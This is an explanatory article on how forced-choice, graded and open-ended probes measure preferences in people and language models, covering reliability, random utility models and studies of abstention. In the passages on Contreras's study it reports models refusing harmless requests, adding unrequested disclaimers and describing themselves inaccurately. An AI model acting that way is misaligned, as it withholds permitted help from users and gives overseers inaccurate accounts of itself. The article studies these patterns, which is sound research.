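# Forced-choice and open-ended probes for measuring the preferences of people and AI systems

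## Probes, preferences and reliability

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a decision-maker wants by questioning it or watching it choose. Pollsters do this with voters, health economists with patients and, in recent years, researchers with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A *probe* is the question or scenario they use. (AI researchers also use the word for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.) A probe can supply a list of answers or leave the respondent to come up with one, and the same respondent's preferences can look quite different depending on the format.

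### One dilemma, several ways to ask

The only ambulance worker in a rural community arrives at a shooting outside a shop and loads a wounded person into the ambulance, which has room for one patient. A partner then reports a second patient inside the shop, in equally serious condition. Police say the first patient is an armed robber and the second is the clerk the robber shot. A questioner can ask "Do you take the robber or the clerk?" or only "What do you do?"

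The question that names two patients is a *forced choice*: the respondent must pick from the listed options and cannot abstain. The bare "What do you do?" calls for an *open-ended response*, which the respondent produces without a list, whether as text, an action or a number. The two kinds of answer can differ even when a respondent sees both the open question and the list. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, gave the ambulance case to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with two options and an instruction to value continuity of care. The model picked the robber, but it also wrote that the best course would be to call another ambulance for the clerk, which was not on the list.

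A forced-choice score records "robber" and discards the suggestion of a second ambulance. That may lose useful information, since a respondent who looks for a way to save both patients differs from one who simply leaves the clerk behind. But suggesting a second ambulance also avoids the question. Moral psychologists have long used forced-choice dilemmas to make respondents trade one value against another, and an answer that avoids the trade-off reveals little about how the respondent would make it.

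Hu and colleagues wrote the case to detect continuing care, their term for a tendency to stay with current patients rather than switch to new ones. This is a *decision attribute*, a lasting tendency that shapes decisions across many situations and that a questioner infers from answers. Their other five attributes are protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, moral desert (favouring patients with more moral merit) and utilitarianism. No theory fixes this list. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work as part of its research on medical triage, and its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* state that no canonical set of attributes exists.

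Several formats sit between the bare pair and the blank page.

*Expanded choice* adds options such as "equal preference", "it depends" or "no opinion". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offered language models the first two. They argued that a binary choice collapses strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome. With the added options, an ambulance worker who is indifferent can say so.

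*Graded forced choice* keeps the two options and records how strongly the respondent favours one. The *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* illustrates it with a five-step scale from "I strongly like Statement 1" to "I strongly like Statement 2". The middle step is "I like both statements equally", so the format can allow a tie. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies a seven-step version to language models, with 30 pairs of statements.

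*Ranking* puts a whole set of options in order. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* gives the example of a respondent who ranks four items B, C, A, D, where paired comparison would require six separate questions. Paired comparison takes longer, but it can reveal circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can represent these preferences, but a respondent asked for a ranking will still produce one.

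Finally, the respondent can *name a price*. When asked what the town should pay for a second ambulance, it chooses the number itself, so the answer is open-ended in form but very narrow in content. Health economists treat this as its own family of methods. *And When I Die*, for example, separates direct questions about willingness to pay, or to accept payment, from designs built on rating, ranking or choice.

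### What an answer can support

If the respondent picks the robber, the questioner learns that the respondent made that choice on this occasion, given this wording and these options. The questioner can defend that claim without a theory of measurement, but usually wanted to learn something else.

A more useful claim is that the respondent would stay with the current patient in similar cases, such as one at a field hospital or one with two burn victims and no crime. The ambulance dilemma is then treated as one draw from a large pool of possible dilemmas. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, use the term *universe score* for a respondent's average score over the whole pool, with error removed. A hospital deciding whether to let a system advise on triage could reasonably settle for this kind of claim, because it wants to know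 what the system will do and may not care why.

The most ambitious claim is that a lasting attribute explains both the individual choice and the pattern of choices. Consistent answers are not enough to support this claim, because different attributes can produce the same answers. A respondent who unloads the robber might care little about continuity of care, or might care a lot about moral desert. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a language model with no special instruction treated a thief first because his injuries were worse. When prompted to give moral desert high priority, it first treated the person who had tried to stop him.

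Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a strict condition for validity that the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. Under this condition, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. This is already hard to show for people, and for language models it is unclear whether the attribute exists at all. Lin points out that a model may endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes things like a persistent self, which nobody has established that these systems have.

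The related distinction between *stated* and *revealed preference* comes from economics, though the terms have since shifted in meaning. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do in markets and stated preferences from their answers about hypothetical markets, a usage that *Scaling up health interventions in resource-poor countries* traces to Paul Samuelson. *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) set out to compare young parents' choices between imaginary vaccination programmes with their decisions about vaccinating their own newborns against hepatitis B. Such comparisons are useful because, according to *Demand and willingness-to-pay for bed nets in Tanzania*, people typically overstate what they will pay when a choice is hypothetical, compared with choices that commit their own money.

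Language-model researchers distinguish stated from revealed preferences differently than economists do. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) define a model's stated preference as its answer to a general question, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They define its revealed preference as its choice in a concrete scenario, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one other person. An economist would call both stated preferences, because the scenario is hypothetical.

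So a gap between the two, in this newer sense, is a gap between a principle and a hypothetical application of it. It doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent fails to act on its words, and sometimes the answers aren't even inconsistent. For example, one of Gu and colleagues' general prompts is about whether *people* put attractiveness above money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter and picks between Veronica and Flora. A respondent could give any combination of answers to the two prompts without contradicting itself.

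### True scores and errors

A respondent that picks the robber today may pick the clerk tomorrow. Classical test theory, the oldest framework in psychometrics, handles this by splitting every score in two:

observed score = true score + error

*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* explains that a respondent's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of a test under identical circumstances. Error is the difference between the score they actually get and their true score. If an ambulance worker stays with the current patient in 8 of 12 dilemmas, but would average 7.5 over many repetitions, the error this time is +0.5. Even a bad test has true scores, so a respondent's true score may not reflect their actual preferences.

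*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the scores of a group of medics have a variance of 5, and true scores account for 4 of that, reliability is 0.8. Reliability therefore depends on the group as well as the test. *We need to talk about reliability* notes that even an extremely accurate measure cannot separate respondents who all have nearly the same score. If every language model picks the same option every time, the answers are perfectly consistent but cannot be used to tell the models apart.

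True scores are invisible, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly, and each method picks up a different source of error.

*Test–retest reliability* is the correlation between results when the same probes are given twice, for example to the same medics in March and in June. For a language model, the equivalent is a fresh run with the same prompt and settings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) says this check is still needed when the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its choice of words) is set to zero. It lists quirks of computer arithmetic and unannounced model updates among the sources of change. It adds that zero temperature, where answers repeat best, may be the setting least like ordinary use.

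*Parallel-forms reliability* is the consistency of answers when a probe is reworded without changing its meaning. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier researchers had reported for GPT models.

*Internal consistency* is the extent to which different probes of the same attribute give related results. It is higher if the medics who stay with the robber also tend to stay with their first patient at the field hospital. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, rises towards 1 as responses to the probes become more strongly correlated.

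*Agreement between raters* matters when answers are open-ended, because someone has to decide whether, for example, "call another ambulance" counts as continuing care. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had people rate language models' free-text answers for qualities such as caution and boldness. The raters' agreement on individual answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect.

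*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. If medics with high continuing-care scores do stay with their first patients on shift, that is evidence that the scores are valid for predicting conduct on shift, but perhaps not for other uses.

### How many probes it takes

A single dilemma is a poor measure of a lasting attribute, because so much of the answer depends on the details of that dilemma. Adding dilemmas helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the amount. If single probes correlate with each other at r, the reliability of a score averaged over k of them is

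r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If the variance of one probe's score is 1, r of it comes from true differences and 1 − r from error. Averaging k probes leaves the true variance unchanged, because the true differences are the same in each probe. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error variance falls to (1 − r)/k. The share of variance from true differences is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to the Spearman–Brown formula.

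Suppose single probes correlate at 0.10, so that the answer to one dilemma barely predicts the answer to another. Twelve probes, the number Hu and colleagues wrote for continuing care, have a combined reliability of 12 × 0.10 / (1 + 11 × 0.10) = 1.2 / 2.1, or 0.57. Forty probes reach 4.0 / 4.9, or 0.82. Reaching 0.90 takes 81 probes, more than twice as many.

Reliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with an outside criterion. As Lin explains, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. One ambulance dilemma with a reliability of 0.10 therefore cannot have a correlation above about 0.32 with conduct on shift, however well it is written. With 12 probes, the limit is 0.76.

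The formula assumes that the probes are interchangeable, meaning that each measures the same thing equally well, with errors unrelated to those of the others. Hand-written dilemmas seldom satisfy this assumption. Ellis and Sijtsma prove that it is stronger than necessary for long tests. If the questioner draws probes at random from a large pool, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, even when the probes measure several attributes. Errors must still be uncorrelated. In their simulations of short tests that mixed attributes, the formula could overestimate the reliability of the lengthened test. A dozen triage dilemmas that confound continuing care with moral desert make up a test of this kind, so 0.57 may be too high.

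It also matters what the questioner adds more of. *A standard for test reliability in group research* pairs each kind of reliability with its own remedy: more items for internal consistency, more raters for agreement between raters, and more retests for test–retest reliability. Putting the ambulance case to a language model forty times is easy and establishes how the model responds to that case. Using forty different dilemmas would average out the peculiarities of ambulances, robbers and clerks, which repeating one case cannot do.

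### Reliable and still wrong

Probe scores can be perfectly reliable yet contain no information about the preference they are meant to measure. For example, a questioner might write 12 probes about continuing care and, without thinking about it, list "stay with the current patient" first in all of them. Suppose the respondents never read the dilemmas, and half always pick the first option while half always pick the second. The first group scores 12 out of 12 and the second scores 0. Each respondent's answers are consistent across all the probes, and a retest gives identical scores. If the questioner swaps the order of the options, the two groups' scores swap too.

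The arithmetic behind this is in Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*. When errors carry over from one occasion to the next, they add to the retest correlation exactly as a real attribute would:

retest correlation = (stability of true scores × reliability) + (correlation of errors × (1 − reliability))

A retest correlation can overstate or understate a test's reliability. If true scores are perfectly stable and errors correlate at 0.90 between the two occasions, a test with a reliability of only 0.30 has a retest correlation of 0.93, which is conventionally called "excellent". If true scores correlate at only 0.80 and errors are independent, a test with a reliability of 0.90 has a retest correlation of 0.72 and looks mediocre. Nobody can tell from the coefficient alone which situation produced it.

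Picking by position is easy to detect by reversing the options. Other faults are harder to detect. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five scales, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 free-text answers from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09.

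Noise in the human ratings does not explain such a low figure. Raters' scores for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, were the most reliable of the five at 0.62, yet their correlation with the models' self-described guardedness was −0.14. For verbosity, the correlation was 0.40. With only 25 models, the estimate for any single scale is imprecise, and this is one researcher's preprint, but the upper confidence limit on the average correlation is 0.18, far lower than alphas above 0.93 might suggest. Question format also mattered. Contreras wrote both direct statements for the models to rate and short scenarios with four options to measure the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

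## What a forced choice measures, and how it treats indifference

To infer a preference from a forced choice, a questioner has to assume something about how preferences lead to choices. Most analysts assume a *random utility model*, in which each option has a value to the respondent (its utility) plus a random error, and the respondent chooses the option with the higher total. With enough choices, the analyst can estimate the values. Analysts who use this model assume that the values exist before anyone asks about them, which critics of forced choice dispute.

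### From values to choice probabilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, with normally distributed errors. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version that is easier to calculate with. Each option has a strength w, and A beats B with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B). Writing each strength as exp(u) and dividing through by exp(u_A) gives the logistic form:

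P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the ambulance worker values staying with the robber and switching to the clerk equally, the difference in utility is 0 and the chance of either pick is 50%. A difference of 1 in favour of staying raises the chance of staying to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Thurstone's normal curve has almost the same shape, and both are still used. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) starts from Thurstone's version, which also underlies Thurstonian item response theory, a way of scoring personality questionnaires.

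Choice frequencies don't determine the zero point or the scale of the utilities. Adding 5 to both options' utilities leaves the frequencies unchanged, so only the difference between them has meaning, and that difference is measured relative to the size of the random error. A respondent who cares a great deal about continuity but is somewhat erratic can therefore produce the same data as one who cares a little and is very steady, with both staying with the robber 95% of the time.

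### How much one pick is worth

Suppose a questioner wants to measure θ, how strongly a respondent leans towards staying with a current patient. Each dilemma pulls towards leaving with some strength b, which is larger if, say, a new patient is in much worse condition. The chance that the respondent stays is then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Statisticians measure what an answer contributes to an estimate of θ by its *Fisher information*. This is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, a function that tracks how well each possible θ accounts for the answer. In this model the slope is 1 − p if the respondent stays and −p if the respondent switches, so the average square is

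p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

One pick has an information of 0.25 at p = 0.5, where the dilemma's pull equals the respondent's leaning. The information falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95, because the questioner already knew what the respondent would probably do. These figures assume a slope of 1. If the chance of staying changes more steeply with θ − b, the information grows with the square of the slope.

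Information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twelve perfectly placed dilemmas give a total of 3 and a standard error of 0.58, while fifty give 12.5 and 0.28. If the estimate is 0, the 95% interval for θ after twelve dilemmas runs from about −1.1 to 1.1, which corresponds to staying between 24% and 76% of the time on a dilemma with no pull either way. After fifty, that range narrows to between 37% and 63%.

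Those are best cases. A respondent with θ = 3 who gets twelve dilemmas with b = 0 stays about 95% of the time, and the standard error rises to 1.32. It would take about 63 of these dilemmas to match the precision of twelve well-placed ones. Such a respondent also has a good chance of staying in all twelve, and the data would then place no upper limit on θ.

*Adaptive placement* avoids much of this waste. The questioner starts with two equally injured patients. If the respondent stays, the next dilemma has a sicker newcomer, and if the respondent then switches, the newcomer after that is less sick. Each answer moves the next dilemma towards the point where the respondent is about equally likely to stay or switch. For the respondent with θ = 3, three badly placed dilemmas followed by nine well-placed ones would have a standard error of about 0.65, half that of the fixed set. However, respondents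 answer different dilemmas, so comparing them requires knowing how strongly each dilemma favours switching. A questioner usually estimates this from earlier respondents' answers, and a scale built from medics' answers may not suit a language model.

The other way to get more from each probe is to record how strongly the respondent prefers an option, as well as which one they pick. In Thurstone's model, the respondent feels a continuous degree of preference, and the answer format divides it into categories. Bürkner treats a binary choice as the lower limit on the information captured and a fully continuous answer as the upper limit. By his formula, a binary choice keeps 64% of the information in the underlying difference when the options are evenly matched, but only 22% when the respondent would choose one of them 95% of the time. A graded choice with five well-spaced steps keeps 92% and 68%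 in the same two cases. Grading therefore helps most with lopsided pairs, provided that respondents use the steps as the model assumes.

### Four states behind the same answer

When a medic picks the robber once, at least four states of mind could lie behind it.

| State of the respondent | Difference in utility | Chance of picking the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for staying | 3 | 95% |
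| Weak preference for staying | 0.4 | 60% |
| Indifference | 0 | 50% |
| No preference | None exists | Not defined by the model |

An indifferent respondent has compared the options and found them equally good, while a respondent with no preference has not ranked them at all, even as a tie. The latter may, for example, see no common scale for measuring loyalty to a patient and sympathy for a victim.

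It takes fairly few repetitions of a forced choice to distinguish a strong preference from a weak one, indifference, or no preference. Telling a weak preference from indifference takes more, because even after a hundred repetitions, a rate of 60% is only two standard errors from 50%. Repetition can't distinguish indifference from having no preference, because both can produce an even split.

Economists have used small bonuses to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare two options. A small bonus on either option should decide the choice for someone who is indifferent, but it may make no difference to someone who finds the options hard to compare. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that uses this idea. People could commit to a lottery with slightly raised prizes, commit to a slightly raised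 sum of cash, or keep both the lottery and the cash open for a week without either bonus. Someone indifferent between the lottery and the cash has no reason to wait, since either bonus is a clear gain. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore took giving up both bonuses as a sign that the person could not rank the two. However, someone who expects to learn something during the week could also have a good reason to wait.

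The usual way of testing language models removes even the information that repeating a question would provide. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the labels "A" and "B". Under deterministic decoding (temperature zero), the software always prints the most probable one. A model that gives "A" 51% and a model that gives it 99% both answer "A" every time, so a near-tie looks like a firm preference.

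Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic decoding, and they argue that their value rankings are therefore stable across identical runs and reflect genuine tendencies in the models, not noise. But the rankings would be just as stable if the models had favored every answer by only 51% to 49%. Random utility models infer the strength of a preference from the noise in repeated choices, so deterministic decoding also removes the information needed to measure strength.

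One remedy is to read the probabilities directly, where the developer exposes them. Another is to sample many answers at an ordinary temperature. A third is to vary the dilemma. If a model's answer flips when the newcomer's injuries go from moderate to severe, the flip point measures how strongly the model leans, without relying on randomness in its answers. With adaptive placement, each answer halves the range in which the flip point can lie, so five answers narrow it to a thirty-second of its original width.

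### Whether forcing an answer creates the preference

The case against forced choice as a measure of preference can be set out in four steps.

1. A forced choice yields a pick for every pair of options, whatever the respondent thinks.
2. An analyst who builds a ranking from the picks treats each one as showing that the respondent likes the chosen option at least as much as the other.
3. That is justified only if the respondent already ranked every pair, ties included. Economists call this assumption *completeness*.
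4. Some respondents have no ranking for some pairs. For those pairs, the ranking comes from the question.

Completeness is usually listed as an axiom of rational choice alongside transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), but it has less intuitive support. Someone with circular preferences is making some kind of mistake, but it is harder to say what is wrong with someone who cannot rank two careers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues recount that Amartya Sen distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from a lack of information, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values that more information would not settle.

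Defenders of completeness reply that the medic will load one patient or the other, so there is always a fact about what the medic would do, and that fact is all they mean by "preference". On this definition step 4 is false, but the word becomes less useful. If the medic's pick depends on which patient the question mentions first, then the medic "prefers" the robber under one wording and the clerk under another, and neither pick helps a hospital know what to expect next week. Experiments can address part of this dispute. If people improvise when forced to pick between unranked options, those picks should be less consistent with one another than picks they make freely. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made that prediction in 1957, when they wrote that circular choices often arise because subjects force choices between options they cannot compare.

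*Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) reports seven studies of when shoppers put off a decision. Deferral depended on how close the options were in overall attractiveness, and it also changed when the same options were made to seem closer. These results did not fit the idea that people defer because trade-offs are difficult. When options are nearly tied, a forced choice reveals least about how the respondent ranks them.

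In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson studied how forcing people to choose changes what they pick. When consumers were also allowed to choose nothing, options that were average on everything and options that were a compromise between two extremes lost a larger proportion of their customers than other options did. This conflicts with the simplest form of the logistic model, in which the ratio between the chances of picking A and B is exp(u_A − u_B) whatever else is on the list, so adding "none of these" should not change it. The result suggests that some people pick the compromise because they have to pick something and it is the easiest choice to defend. An analyst who had only the forced choices would read these picks as a preference for moderation.

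Ambivalence is also different from finding two options close in value. In six studies, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002), in *Coping with Ambivalence*, removed the neutral answer from questions about products. Removing it changed people's judgements of options that combined strong good features with strong bad ones. People who would have chosen the neutral answer therefore don't just split at random among the remaining answers.

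Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested the Luce and Raiffa prediction with real goods. They showed people every menu of two to five headsets from a set of five, 26 menus in all. Some participants had to choose from each menu, while the others could answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won the headset of their choice from a randomly drawn menu. These winners paid a fee if they had deferred on that menu (£1 in the first experiment, £0.50 in the second), or a larger fee if they changed an earlier pick. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then checked whether each person's picks fitted a single ranking of the headsets.

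Of the 128 people who were forced to choose, 57% were perfectly consistent, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer, counting only the menus where they chose. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018), but not in either experiment alone. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred at nearly half of their menus.

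This makes the two groups hard to compare, because someone who makes 13 choices has fewer chances to contradict themselves than someone who makes 26. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the share who were consistent by luck. Luck accounts for almost none of the forced choosers' consistency, so their score stays at 0.570, while the other group's score falls to 0.609. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4, so most of the original difference may come from making fewer choices rather than better ones.

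The better evidence for the prediction is which participants were inconsistent. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how easily they make decisions. Among forced choosers, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, against 47% of the least decisive third. When deferral was allowed, the figures were 72% and 78%. Forcing a choice seems to have reduced consistency mainly among people who find choosing hard, as one would expect if they were the ones without a ranking.

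Two other results limit the conclusion. In a further experiment on choices between pairs of money lotteries, the groups did not differ overall in consistency. And among people forced to choose a headset, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Leaving out everyone's first five decisions cut the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. Perhaps some people had no ranking at the start and worked one out because they had to. If so, the critics are right that the questions created the preference, but it then behaved like a real one for the rest of the session, though nobody checked whether it was still there a month later.

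### What "no opinion" options lose

If forcing a choice invents preferences, the obvious fix is to let respondents opt out. Pollsters have argued about offering an opt-out for decades, and the best-known evidence indicates that it has a drawback. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys that compared questions with and without a "no opinion" option.

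There are two competing accounts of what happens when a survey offers a "no opinion" option. In the first, only people without opinions choose it, so the remaining answers are better. In the second, the option tempts people to *satisfice*, or do just enough work to get through the interview, so someone who could have reported a real view after a few seconds' thought says "no opinion" instead.

The pattern of who opted out favoured the second account. Those who chose "no opinion" were mostly people with less education, people who put little effort into answering and people who could answer in secret instead of aloud. People also chose it more often for questions late in the interview. Less educated people might really have fewer opinions on policy, but a question's place in the interview has no obvious connection to whether people have a view on it. More importantly, answers were about as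 consistent over time without the option, and responded about as well to a deliberate change in the question. If forcing people to choose had produced many improvised answers, both measures should have been worse. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may remove some meaningful opinions without improving the rest.

*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) says this became the conventional wisdom in survey research. It notes that the interviews took place face to face or by telephone around 1990, and argues that this view should be reassessed.

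The survey results and the headset results conflict less than they seem to. In the surveys, opting out was free and saved effort. In the headset experiments, participants had to pay to opt out and still had to choose in the end, so saving effort was a poor reason to do it. Paying to opt out is therefore better evidence of a missing preference than opting out for free. A free "no opinion" option attracts both people who have no view and people who would rather not work out what theirs is, and the answers alone don't show the proportions.

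### "Mind the Gap": three protocols, three conclusions

The closest equivalent with language models is a study that Mahajan and colleagues published in January 2026. They compared 24 models, varying only whether the models could decline to take a side, and measured how closely stated preferences (answers to general questions) matched revealed ones (choices in specific scenarios).

They borrowed the materials from LitmusValues, a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025). Chiu's group drew up a list of 16 values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. The list includes truthfulness, privacy, justice and protection, as well as more practical qualities such as creativity and adaptability. For stated preferences, a model compares the values two at a time, answering questions such as which is more important to uphold.

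AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of scenarios, measures the model's revealed preferences by having it choose between two actions in each. Chiu's group started with 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, and had a language model expand each into ten detailed scenarios. In one scenario, the respondent is an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Another language model listed the values behind each action, and people checked the lists. For example, reporting a lie might count toward truthfulness, while letting it stand to save a life might count toward both protection and care.

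When a model picks an action, each value that supports that action gets a win and each value that supports the other action gets a loss. Each value then gets an Elo rating from its wins and losses over 3,000 dilemmas, as chess players do from their games. Elo uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the stated ranking of the 16 values with the revealed ranking. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

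Mahajan and colleagues did this under three protocols. The first forced a choice on both the general questions and the dilemmas. The second added "equal" and "depends" as options for the general questions only, and the third added them for both.

The models often chose the new neutral options. On the general questions, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The models differed more on the dilemmas. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing sides. Google's small Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and some of Mistral's small models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma.

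Under the first protocol, the correlations varied widely between models. Under the second, they rose for most models, and the largest Llama 3.1 went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Under the third, they fell to near zero or below for many models. Someone who saw only the second result would conclude that these models largely choose by the values they profess, while someone who saw only the third would conclude that their choices are unrelated to those values.

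Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, reasoning that keeping them would create ties everywhere and make a clear ranking impossible. A value's stated rank therefore depends only on its win rate among decisive answers. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness above another value in 3 of 150 comparisons and answers "depends" in the other 147. Truthfulness has a win rate of 100%. If privacy wins 80 comparisons, loses 20 and draws 50, its win rate is 80%, so it ranks below truthfulness even though its rate is based on 100 decisive answers rather than 3.

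Under the second protocol, excluding neutral answers leaves only the comparisons where the model leaned clearly enough to pass up "depends". As expected, these clear leanings predict choices better than vague ones, and Mahajan and colleagues also describe the exclusion as a way to isolate strong preferences. But this means the correlation can rise without the models becoming more consistent. Wording may also contribute, since the forced baseline reproduces the original LitmusValues protocol, whose phrasing varies more than the five matched templates that Mahajan and colleagues wrote. A direct check would be to compute the correlation from the models' *forced* answers to only those comparisons where they later declined to be neutral. If it is just as high, then the filtering explains the rise, and the extra options only helped identify which comparisons to keep.

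Under the third protocol, excluding neutral answers produces something close to an artefact. If a model answers "depends" to nearly every general question and nearly every dilemma, its principles and choices agree, because it declines to rank the values in both settings. The analysis discards all of that agreement and correlates the few answers that remain. Mahajan and colleagues dropped models with over 99% neutral answers, but a model at 95% stays in. They acknowledge that the correlation becomes an unreliable summary in this situation, and they recommend that future work model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

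An "equal" answer fits easily into the kind of threshold model that Bürkner analyses, where the respondent gives the middle answer whenever the difference in utility is too small to matter. A tie then counts as evidence that the two values are close. A "depends" answer is harder to fit. It may mean that the AI model would choose differently in different cases, which isn't a point on the scale between two values. If a detailed scenario has already supplied the circumstances, it may instead mean that the AI model can't compare the options, or that it learned in training to avoid taking sides. Avoiding sides resembles satisficing, in that the answer takes no effort and is hard to fault.

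Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its instructions, telling it to follow the ranking strictly, and repeating the dilemmas. This seldom raised the correlation and often lowered it, and it consistently lowered it for the Claude models. If the stated rankings had captured what drives the models' choices, following them should have been easy. Earlier work by Andy Liu and colleagues, which they cite, found that similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so the length of the list may be part of the problem.

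There is only weak evidence that stated and revealed rankings match more closely in more capable models. Under the second protocol, capability and match had a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models that had capability scores (p = 0.02), but an alternative measure of correlation gives 0.42, which is not significant. The other two protocols show no relationship.

### Abstention, missing information and stipulated indifference

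Models that can abstain do not always show the collapse seen in "Mind the Gap". In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 openly available models trust some kinds of source more than others. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event, attributed to different invented sources. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was correct. Nearly all the models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

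They then repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". With no source attached, two equally plausible tables give no basis for a choice, so abstaining is the sensible response. But without sources, the average probability of the abstain option was below 10% for eight of the 13 models, and it ranged from 0.2% to 59% across all of them. Every model still ranked the four source types without contradictions, and 11 of the 13 gave the same order as under forced choice.

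The lower abstention rates explain part of the contrast with Mahajan and colleagues, but the measurement method probably matters too. Schuster and colleagues measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the sources. If a model gives "Can't be answered" a probability of 55%, the split of the remaining 45% between the two tables still shows which way the source shifted the model. Under deterministic decoding, the same model would have abstained, and the data would not show the shift.

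Neither experiment can show whether an abstention was correct, meaning that the model had no preference to report. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by asking about other agents' preferences. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, lists of what various agents preferred, and asked questions that the lists did not always settle. If an agent prefers a to b and b to c, then it prefers a to c. If nothing in the list connects a and d, the right answer is that the agent's preference between them can't be determined.

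The models did much worse on the open questions, with accuracy near zero in several conditions. They often made an assumption to fill in missing information. When neither of two bundles of items was clearly better, all four models almost always preferred the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. A model can therefore express a definite preference based on incomplete information, and can do so in the same direction every time, which makes the preference look like a stable trait.

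Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" raised accuracy on the open questions by varying amounts. When the models had to trace chains of comparisons, the option helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise open questions, but it also led Claude to choose it when the lists did settle the matter. Household surveys face the same trade-off, because an option that lets one respondent admit ignorance also lets another skip a question they could have answered. Here, the answer key shows when a model has done this.

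*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model handles indifference. Researchers increasingly use language models to play survey respondents, and Ren's group gave a model a description of a respondent's attitude to risk. They then asked for choices unrelated to risk, such as between a bright orange and a dull grey phone case. In one condition the description said that the person strongly prefers muted colours, or vivid ones, and in another it said that the person has no consistent leaning.

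An indifferent person may pick either case, and needn't pick each half the time, but the chances should be the same whether that person is bold or cautious with money. The experimenters switched the described person's attitude to risk and counted how often the chance of picking a given case moved by more than 15 percentage points. This happened in at most 3.6% of 477 test settings when the description stated a definite colour preference, but in 37.7% to 76.3% of them when it stated no preference, depending on which of five models they tested.

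These shifts almost always went in the same direction as the shifts that occurred when the description left out colour altogether, matching in 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where both were large enough to compare. When asked, the models could correctly report that the person had no colour preference, but they didn't choose accordingly.

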